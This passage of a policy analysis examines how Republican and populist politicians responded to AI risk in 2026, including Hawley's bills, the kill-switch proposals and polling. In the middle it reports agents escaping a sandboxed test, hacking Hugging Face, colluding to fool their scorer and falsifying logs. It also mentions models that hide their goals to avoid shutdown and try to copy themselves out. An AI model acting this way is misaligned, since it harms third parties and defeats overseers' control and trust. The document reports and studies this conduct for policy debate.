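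Safety groups' money and staff can explain why Humans First exists, why Kremer ended up leading it, and why 60 Trump supporters signed the same letter in the same week. They also explain the New Orleans meeting, the declaration and that September's Pro-Human Assembly. The Future of Life Institute organised all three and wrote the declaration's preamble.

That money can't explain views the populists already held, as Schachtel conceded. He wrote that Bannon's and Beck's scepticism about AI could fairly be seen as genuine, and that the people behind the coalition "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Allen, the supposed recruit, told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." The dates support him, since he had published his book and coined the slogan first. In New Orleans he had told the other guests that people could inspire a pro-human movement but not engineer one.

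Kremer is a harder case. She has said that protests against data centres caught her attention in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). She told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people commit crimes or kill themselves. Both accounts could be true, and neither is about losing control of AI. But she also said that a year earlier she wouldn't have believed she would be doing this work. In her case, the safety groups probably did turn general sympathy into a full-time campaign.

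AI safety groups don't seem to have kept much control over the alliance. After the split, Humans First shifted its focus to data centres and organised protests in 37 states on July 18. Kremer's announcement mentioned the "dangerous AI systems being built within them", as Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported, but put the data centres first. A safety group directing the campaign would more likely have kept it focused on testing and approval, the demands in the May letter. Such a group might still have welcomed the change, since fewer data centres would mean less computing power for training frontier models.

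The people at the protest that Transformer attended in Kenilworth, New Jersey, seemed to be there of their own accord. More than 30 of them marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain against a data centre planned by the company CoreWeave. Residents had already been fighting it at council meetings. Apart from the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name. A Facebook advertisement had drawn Spaziani in, but there was no record that the group had paid for it. The marchers were angry about the data centre itself, and a promise to build it in another town might have satisfied some of them.

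### What the alliance cost

On the day of the march, Spaziani learned from a journalist that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. She had already received emails from progressives who feared that Humans First stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. She dismissed these, saying her focus was the data centre, but reporters kept asking about the issue. Kremer didn't take part in the attack on the Capitol, though she still believes that Trump won the 2020 election. Cathy Latham, the group's Texas director, signed false ballots certifying that Trump had won Georgia that year, and also signed the May letter.

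The safety groups also lost the bipartisan organisation they had set out to build. McCoy helped plan a separate group for the left, then left before it was ready. Allen, who had come up with the name Humans First and disliked both parties, quit over the split. Even after the relaunch, some pro-business conservatives feared Kremer because of her record on January 6. Nathan Leamer, who helps run Leading the Future's advocacy arm, said in May that no one was better than Kremer at "storming buildings".

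Progressives who stayed in the wider alliance took a different risk. Spitfire News pointed out that Republicans would probably enforce any federal law the coalition won under Trump, and that its left-wing members would have little say in how they did so. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan town hall raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance, but the organisers were promoting a Florida bill that would bar children from using companion chatbots without a parent's permission. To comply, a company might have to check every user's identity.

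## How did Hawley and Bannon respond when AI companies asked for regulation?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development and government regulation. Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon were both suspicious, but Bannon already wanted the slowdown the executives were proposing, while Hawley wanted to talk about who would pay for the damage. Before then, fear of the technology and distrust of the companies had usually led politicians to the same position, because most of the companies were resisting regulation. After the request, politicians who mainly feared losing control of AI had a reason to welcome it and hold the companies to it, while those who mainly distrusted the industry had a reason to ask what the companies stood to gain.

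### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. The test environment should have had no internet access, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

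METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent assessment on August 26. It found that more than 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the system that scored their performance worked, so that they could fool it. Some also falsified records of the commands they had run, though METR described this as small-scale. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do any of this, so it was a failure of control, though a limited one that people eventually stopped.

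The first politicians to respond treated the break-in as a security failure. Andy Ogles, a Republican representative from Tennessee, and the Democrat Delia Ramirez requested a briefing on how the models had got past OpenAI's safeguards. According to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, they wrote that "Safety, security, and innovation must coexist." On September 3, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a bill to help companies identify the AI agents on their networks and who was behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

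The following week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slowing the development of more powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to NPR.

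There was evidence that the companies meant their requests for regulation, but also that they were still protecting themselves. OpenAI had slowed the release of one of its models after the break-in, which is a lot to give up just for show. But it had redacted parts of its report on the incident. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to the company citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside audit and provided data on only one week of the agents' operation.

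### Hawley's letter to Altman

On September 9, Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a six-page letter opening an investigation. Axios reported that he cited three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He said he would examine the Hugging Face breach "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

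In his earlier speeches and articles, Hawley had said almost nothing about AI escaping its makers' control. In this letter he addressed that risk more directly than he had anywhere else, writing of "autonomous collusion and subversion of human oversight", a phrase that would fit among the definitions in the Risk Evaluation Act. He called this "alarming enough", but said he was more alarmed by evidence that OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue.

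Hawley's accusation went further than METR's findings. METR had not determined when OpenAI learned what the agents were doing, and had mostly examined a single week in July. But it noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so it is fair to ask when OpenAI knew. Hawley acknowledged the assessment's limits and asked for a complete timeline. He also complained that the auditors could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. Someone concerned only about losing control of AI would have wanted the same access, because that model is the best evidence of why the attack happened.

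On September 15, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal testing programme. They said that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to computer networks, Solender reported. They wrote that Congress could not put off legislating on "frontier AI risks" much longer, and added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." This was Hawley's clearest request that month for a policy aimed at loss of control, though it is not publicly known which senator wrote which parts of the letter.

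### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley held a hearing on September 30 titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Three of the five witnesses work on the problem of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. Committee chairs usually choose most of the witnesses, so Hawley was evidently willing to have the technical argument heard.

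The witnesses made that argument in much more detail than he ever has. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, said that AI now writes almost all of the leading companies' code, and that future swarms of agents would be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and could learn to hide their goals to avoid a shutdown. He wanted Congress to require companies to give independent researchers the same access as employees throughout a model's development (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Chris Painter, METR's president, said that agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for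 Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he was impatient with executives who said it did. MeriTalk reported that he wanted less "talk about the end of the world" from people who then refused the blame, and more about holding their companies accountable. Three weeks earlier, his own letter had included similar warnings from a researcher who was resigning and from others below the top of the company. Chief executives had since begun giving such warnings too. Hawley seems to have used the warnings as evidence against the companies without deciding whether they were true. He didn't contradict himself, because he never endorsed the 10 percent figure.

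### Why an antitrust exemption matters

Hawley also accused the companies of wanting an antitrust exemption and wanting to write the regulations themselves, and he answered "no, no, no" to both.

Refusing an antitrust exemption makes it harder for AI companies to slow development. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. If Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised one another not to release a stronger model for six months, a court might treat the promise as a cartel. An exemption would let them pause together, whereas each has little reason to pause alone because its rivals would overtake it.

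The exemption would also let the richest companies in the field meet in private and decide how much to compete. They could keep out a new rival and say they were doing it for safety, so Hawley's suspicion is reasonable. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the exemption to safety agreements, requiring a federal official to approve each one, and having the exemption expire after a few years. Or it could order every developer to slow down, so that they wouldn't need an agreement. Hawley rejected the exemption outright, and neither the Risk Evaluation Act nor the bill he was about to announce would require the companies to slow down.

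### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable for hacking by AI agents. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already bans hacking and lets victims who lose at least $5,000 sue. But the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that this law generally requires somebody to have acted intentionally or knowingly. An agent that breaks into a server as a shortcut has no intent that a court would recognise, and the company running it may not know about the break-in.

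The bill would get round this problem in two ways, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Whoever operates an agent would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage. The developer would be liable, in both civil and criminal court, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Civil liability means paying compensation, while criminal liability can mean prison. Murphy said that heads of AI companies would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time". The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop a company that commits or attempts a hacking offence.

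In July, this would have applied to OpenAI as both the developer and the operator. OpenAI clearly knew that its agents might be able to hack, since it was testing whether they could. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI's lawyers could say that the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. The victim's lawyers could answer that agents had been using forbidden message boards since May, and that a reasonable company would have stopped the tests.

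A developer that took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of its agent would have a good defence. That makes the bill more lenient than the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley had introduced with Dick Durbin a year earlier and which includes strict liability. He was already describing AI as an ordinary product then. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, he compared it to a defective toy car that injures a child. He had therefore chosen liability as a remedy before the Hugging Face attack gave him a new example.

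The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that lied to its testers without breaking into anything. In practice, it might also not apply to an agent that took over its own developer's computers, because the developer would be the victim and would be unlikely to sue. That gap matters because a model trying to escape would probably start with those computers.

RedState, a conservative site, compared the bill to making a car manufacturer pay when a robber uses one of its cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal deliberately uses an agent to steal, at least if the developer had taken sensible precautions. But it doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI was testing an agent it had built and the agent broke into Hugging Face's systems on its own.

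### Can liability prevent a loss of control?

Hawley expects companies to take more care with their AI agents if they must pay for the damage those agents cause. This is a good argument about ordinary hacking, but liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters because no company can pay out more than it owns, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $2 billion on precautions that would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The precautions would save society $10 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the precautions would save its shareholders only $1 billion on average. A company that cared only about its shareholders would skip them, even if it knew it would be sued after a disaster.

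Prison partly closes this gap, because bankruptcy doesn't shorten an executive's sentence. It would still do little to prevent the worst cases, because no court would be left to punish anyone for extinction. Executives who believe in that danger already have a stronger reason than prison to avoid it, and those who don't won't expect to be prosecuted.

The best argument for liability is that small and large failures may have the same causes, such as weak isolation and managers who ignore early warnings. If every small break-in cost a company money, it might fix those problems before its models became more dangerous. But small break-ins may cost very little. OpenAI found no evidence of broader harm to the four other services its agents entered, so the compensation there might have been trivial. Congress could let courts award extra damages based on how bad an incident might have become, though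 judges would have to estimate the cost of harm that didn't happen.

Victims also have to know whom to sue. An attack hit RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May 2026, and independent researchers only later traced it to a swarm of OpenAI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright. OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents that falsify their own records would make attacks even harder to trace, and a company that fixes only the failures it can see might end up with agents that hide them better. Even when victims find the right company, someone else may have to pay for the damage. Dickinson Wright notes that one large provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

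These problems are a reason to add rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion piece, suggests limiting agents' access to passwords, requiring a person to approve their most consequential actions, and keeping strict logs. Such rules could bind a company that no lawsuit would deter, but they aren't foolproof either, since OpenAI's agents got out even though the company had tried to isolate them from the internet.

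Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, proposed strict liability when an AI cyberattack kills or seriously injures someone. A company could then no longer defend itself by showing that it had reasonable safeguards, though the limit on what it can pay would remain.

By the end of September, Hawley had made loss of control a firm part of his case against the industry, which it hadn't been before. He evidently thinks that agents can go rogue, and he can want companies held liable when they do without deciding whether AI could cause extinction. But liability under his new bill depends on whether the company was careless, and a scientist worried about losing control would also ask what happens when a careful company fails. By the report's test, then, his main objection is still to the companies. The Risk Evaluation Act remains the exception, and he was still asking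 for a vote on it.

### Trump, Johnson and the Republicans on the subcommittee

President Trump rejected the warnings. On September 14 he wrote on Truth Social that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also said that week that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president, meaning himself.

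House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, telling CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election. On September 29 he and Trump met AI executives at the White House, where the executives signed voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal replied at Hawley's hearing the next day that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound".

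Two Republicans at the hearing worried more about China than about the agents. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China.

A liability law might well slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors. But agents that ignore their instructions are little use in competing with China, and they can hurt the country that builds them. According to Dickinson Wright, rogue agents have reportedly tried to hack the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Scott and Ernst would have a stronger argument if they could show that the rules would slow American companies without making their agents any more reliable.

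### Bannon and Sanders

Bannon publicly disagreed with Trump after the president's remark about guardrails, telling NPR, "This is one we're going to have to disagree on." He wanted immediate executive action. He had also been demanding a slowdown in AI development to give the government time to write rules, a position close to Amodei's and Altman's.

But Bannon didn't trust the companies' reasons, and suspected that the largest laboratories wanted rules as a "moat" against competitors. Trump was also suspicious of an industry that asks for its own regulation, but he predicted that the rules would ruin the companies. Regulation could protect the biggest companies or hurt them, depending on the rules. Expensive paperwork favours a company that can afford lawyers, while a strict cap on the power of new models would hurt the company with the most advanced one.

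Bannon suggested the Atomic Energy Commission as a model for an AI regulator, an awkward choice given his suspicions. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 partly because those two jobs conflicted. An AI regulator with both jobs could easily end up protecting the industry.

Bannon spoke straight after Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15. Curi reported that Bannon said Americans were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Sanders attacked the same concentration of power and challenged AI executives to stop funding political groups that oppose candidates who want guardrails.

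Sanders, by contrast, treated the executives' warnings as a reason to stop them from making AI more advanced. He said that company leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. His bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. Sanders is as hostile to the industry as Bannon is, but he still takes its warnings seriously. Bannon's worry about a moat partly applies to the bill, since a pause would also stop smaller companies from catching up.

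The two men disagreed most about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with it, while Bannon wanted a complete break and told the Assembly that cutting China off should come before regulating AI at home. In the post where he called the danger a hoax, Trump claimed that Xi Jinping had just said China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. If that was accurate, Sanders's treaty would be difficult to get.

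That order of priorities suggests that losing control of AI isn't Bannon's main fear. Agents built by an American company broke into Hugging Face, and a complete ban on selling chips to China would not have prevented it. His defence is that Washington can safely slow its own companies only once China can't overtake them. But then the domestic rules have to wait until the quarantine works, and American laboratories could keep building more powerful agents in the meantime.

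Still, his position in September is some evidence that his concern goes beyond hostility to the companies. He had asked for a slowdown before the executives did, and he kept asking for it after they agreed, even though he thought they might profit. If he simply opposed whatever Silicon Valley wanted, he would have changed sides. It would help to know whether he'd accept a strict regulator that made AI safer but left the "oligarchs" as rich and powerful as before, but neither NPR nor Curi reported that anyone asked him.

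## Do other Republican lawmakers and voters share these fears?

Josh Hawley has found much more Republican support for keeping children away from AI companions than for testing frontier models. With Richard Blumenthal, he introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, which covers testing, in September 2025 and the GUARD Act, which covers companions, a month later. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) lists six other Republicans who had joined that bill by May 2026: Katie Britt, Mike Lee, James Lankford, Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Marsha Blackburn. In mid-2026 Blackburn was the only other Republican who had joined the Risk Evaluation Act. Legisletter counted 14 Republicans who hadn't signed it on the Commerce Committee, where the bill was pending.

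The GUARD Act's success in committee can't explain why it drew more Republican cosponsors than the Risk Evaluation Act, because the gap opened earlier. Cotton, Lankford and Lee had joined Britt on the GUARD Act by December 2025, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). No Republican joined the Risk Evaluation Act until Blackburn did in March.

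### Why senators signed one bill and not the other

Republican senators seem reluctant to put new duties on AI companies for almost any reason except to protect children, so their lack of support for a bill on runaway AI doesn't necessarily mean they aren't worried about it. They stayed away from most of Hawley's other AI bills too. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, which compared the bills in 2026, listed only Democrats beside him on his copyright bill and his bill on layoffs. He was the only cosponsor of Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act.

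Some Republican lawmakers may also fear losing control of AI but dislike this bill. *Reason* wrote that the bill would let the Energy Department nationalise a model it judged dangerous. The bill has a clause on nationalisation but does not grant that power, and a Republican senator would have to explain the clause to voters who had heard that it did.

The two bills also went to different committees. The GUARD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal both sit and which approved it 22 to 0, while the Risk Evaluation Act went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee. Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in Judiciary, but he said it still needed revisions, and earlier that week he had introduced a rival bill built around parent-managed family accounts, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). As with his vote on the moratorium, his vote is a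 reason not to treat all 22 senators as firm supporters.

Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots attended the Judiciary Committee vote, so any senator who voted no would have had to justify it to them. Any bill about loss of control is at a disadvantage, whatever senators privately believe, because the catastrophe it aims to prevent has no victims yet who could attend.

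Republicans are also willing to vote on household electricity costs. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that would protect households from some of the costs of data centres, Crowell & Moring reported. There weren't enough Democrats to reach 73, so at least two dozen Republicans must have voted yes. Many of them probably wanted the faster permits more than the protection for households. The Senate hasn't held a similar vote on any bill to control frontier models.

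### Moran and the off-switch

The House Republicans who have done most on control of advanced AI don't come from the populist campaigns. Nathaniel Moran represents a district in East Texas, and Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who works with him, describes him as a conservative. In June 2026 Moran introduced a bill that would make developers report dangerous behaviour by their most capable models to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, reportable incidents include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of model weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders.

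Moran's bill, unlike Hawley's, would have given the maker of the imaginary model Heron a week to report that the model had switched off its own logs, provided the department had put Heron on its list of covered models.

On July 23, after the attack on Hugging Face, Moran and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. Penalties would run up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

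The Commerce Department had already acted without such a law. Its June 12 order under export-control rules led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu argues that the bill is needed because officials had to improvise with a trade rule that offered no option between inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". This is a good argument even for a Republican who distrusts federal power, because the government has shown that it will act in an emergency anyway, and a company would be better off knowing the thresholds in advance.

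Sources differ on when officials could use the kill switch. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes an order against a system that *can* cause catastrophic harm, while Crowell & Moring describes one against a system that has caused certain catastrophic incidents. The difference matters a lot for loss of control, because a model that has already caused a catastrophe may be hard to switch off.

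A switch also works only on copies that the developer can reach. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who endorsed the bill, pointed out that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves onto outside servers. If one succeeded, the copy would keep running even if the developer turned off all its own computers. The bill would therefore help most with failures that people notice early, and Moran's reporting bill would make early detection more likely.

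Unlike most Republican critics of AI, Moran doesn't blame anyone when he explains his bill. "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build," he said, adding that AI should keep advancing. He worries about a system that people can't stop, whoever built it, so he is a clearer example than Hawley or Bannon of a Republican who fears the technology itself.

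Press statements are limited evidence of what a politician believes, and some of the people who helped the populists also helped Moran. Brendan Steinhauser, who had recommended Amy Kremer to lead the right-wing half of Humans First, endorsed both of Moran's bills. So did Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who said Moran was leading "a new vanguard" in his party.

### Obernolte, the September letter and the caucus

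Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants federal rules on frontier models partly so that states will write fewer of their own. His FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. That official could license independent organisations to assess how AI companies work and respond to the risks they find, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Companies' duties would depend on their revenue and resources. A company that ignored an emergency order to stop work could face civil or criminal penalties.

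Trahan's rewrite would go further on loss of control and leave the states more power. Lau and colleagues reported that companies would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does most of the work of developing its own successors, and undergo audits of it. Either change could explain Obernolte's reluctance to sign on, but the weaker limits on state laws seem the more likely reason, since he had accepted an emergency power to halt dangerous work in his original bill.

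In mid-September, days after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, Obernolte and two other Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, joined seven Democrats in a letter asking House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. "The Congress may not receive another warning shot," they wrote, as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

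According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, Speaker Mike Johnson had just told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI, and that regulation had to be a partnership with the companies. The letter contained a good reply: OpenAI had disclosed that for roughly a week it didn't know its own model had hacked Hugging Face. The company may well understand the technology better than any congressman does, but it still didn't know what its agents were doing. Johnson sent the House home a day early for the election campaign.

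After the election, Moran became a co-chair of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Their announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the risks. Another 26 members joined at the start, seven of them Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) called that number notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

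Fewer than one in 20 House Republicans (eight, including Moran) belonged to the caucus at its launch. Three of them (Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy and Blake Moore) represent Utah, where the White House had helped kill a frontier safety bill nine months earlier. Moore is also the lead Republican on the House version of the GUARD Act. Joining a caucus requires little of a member, and a Democrat's office published the wording about loss of control, so it isn't clear how many of the eight would have chosen those words.

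Pat Harrigan of North Carolina also introduced a bill with Whitesides in August to monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. Whitesides's office presented the bill as a way to reduce the risk of superintelligence (Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

### Who has moved legislation further?

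None of these bills had become law by December 2026. The table shows how far each had got by the latest count available.

| Bill | Subject | Republican support | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Chatbots and children | Hawley and six cosponsors | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing of frontier models | Hawley and one cosponsor | Waiting in Senate Commerce Committee |
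| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Obernolte, with 11 cosponsors from both parties | Introduced July 2026, rewrite under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut models down | Moran as co-author | Introduced July 2026 |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI systems that do AI research | Harrigan as co-author | Introduced August 2026 |

Obernolte's and Hawley's bills on loss of control drew similarly little support. Obernolte's had 11 cosponsors in the House and Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act had two in the Senate, between 2 and 3 percent of the members in each chamber. Obernolte introduced his bill ten months after Hawley did, when the Hugging Face attack had made the subject much easier to raise.

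The dates are consistent with Hawley putting the subject on the Republican agenda and others following him. But the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations is poor evidence that he influenced them, because President Biden had already used that number in his 2023 executive order. Moran and Obernolte have cited recent incidents and national security, concerns they could have arrived at without Hawley.

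The House members' bills do more than Hawley's to address a loss of control, with reporting deadlines, independent auditors and an explicit power to stop a dangerous system. Those features also make them easier to use as the basis for a law. Hawley is well ahead on protecting children, because his GUARD Act is the only bill in the table to have cleared a committee. *Reason*, which opposes nearly all of these bills, thought it was the most likely to pass of the AI bills it surveyed. The House and Senate still disagree about online safety more broadly. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators have called a package that passed the House "toothless".

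Populists were also more effective at blocking legislation. Bannon's audience helped to defeat preemption twice, while Obernolte was offering a version of it.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, who is not a populist, spent September reworking, with Cruz's help, an AI bill that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had introduced in 2023. WLRN, citing Politico, reported that drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harms from their models. Thune could have moved a bill faster than any other Republican because the majority leader decides what reaches the Senate floor, which helps a bill more than having many cosponsors. However, he would hold that job only until January.

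### What Republican states did with their power

The Senate's vote in 2025 left states free to regulate AI, and Republican states have mostly used that freedom to target specific harms. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to produce child sexual abuse images. Because the law depends on the developer's intent, it doesn't cover a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

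Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025 to give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, stop companies from using people's likenesses without consent, and keep the cost of data centres off household electricity bills. These are close to Hawley's causes, and none depends on AI escaping control. By the middle of 2026, states of all kinds were passing protections for minors because Congress hadn't, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

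Democratic states passed the frontier safety laws. On the day Hawley introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act. Weigel reported that its author, Alex Bores, had become the first target of the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, when he ran for Congress. Illinois has since also passed a frontier law.

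Republican legislators care more about frontier risk than this apparent partisan split suggests. Doug Fiefia's frontier bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent before the White House stepped in. Trump's December 2025 executive order told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, so a Republican governor could sign a chatbot law without crossing the president, but couldn't count on that with a frontier law.

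A Republican legislator might also think that California's AI safety law makes another one unnecessary. A developer sells the same model in Tennessee as in California, so a safety plan it writes to comply with California law also protects people in Tennessee. A state's laws on deepfakes or companion chatbots do less for people in other states, since a company can often change its service state by state.

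### What polls show about Republican voters

Most polls that politicians cite show that Americans are uneasy about AI, which is much easier to establish than a fear of losing control of it. A November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman found that 32 percent of Americans were confident about AI and 17 percent wanted more of it in everyday life. Weigel, who reported these figures, thought worries about unchecked AI weren't firmly tied to either party. The figures cover all Americans, so they don't establish what Republicans in particular think. Someone can also lack confidence in AI because it gets facts wrong, without fearing a loss of control.

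The most relevant result comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation. Lieu's office cited the institute's finding that 86 percent of voters, including a majority of Republicans, support requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The office didn't give the exact figure for Republicans, the sample size, the dates or the question wording.

If the overall number is right, arithmetic supports the claim that a majority of Republicans were in favour. If Republicans made up a third of the sample and accounted for all 14 percent of voters who didn't support the idea, those voters would be about 42 percent of Republicans, leaving 58 percent in favour. The real figure is probably higher, since some Democrats and independents must have disagreed too.

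But support for an off-switch doesn't show that people expect to need one. Most people would also support fire extinguishers in schools without worrying much about fires. People are likely to favor a safety feature when a poll question includes no downside, and an advocacy group has little reason to mention one. A harder question would be whether federal officials should be able to shut down an American company's best model even if a Chinese company then took the lead. Republicans who trust Trump on China might answer that quite differently.

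The same caution applies to polls on mandatory testing and preemption. "Should companies test dangerous AI before releasing it?" and "Should Washington have to approve new AI products?" could describe the same law. A sponsor who wanted more regulation would choose the first wording, which mentions the danger, while a trade group would choose the second, which mentions Washington. On preemption, a pollster could ask about "protecting states' rights" or about "one national standard", and many Republicans like both.

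Existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of the public's worries about AI. A ranking measures priorities better than a yes-or-no question because it compares worries with each other. This one covers the general public rather than Republicans, but it fits the way Hawley campaigns.

### The November 2026 midterms

In NBC's exit poll for the midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues reported. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called these issues a "crucial or major factor". Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

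The exit-poll question combined two subjects. A voter angry about a substation behind her house, a voter afraid of superintelligence and a construction worker who hoped a data centre would hire him would all have said yes. The ballot measures at least show which way voters leaned on data centres, but they don't show what voters thought about frontier models, and the published results don't separate Republican voters from Democratic ones.

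In midterm polling cited by the new House caucus, 43 percent of voters trusted neither party on AI. That gave a Republican like Hawley some reason to keep talking about the danger of AI, although his party had just lost badly while its president was calling that danger a hoax.

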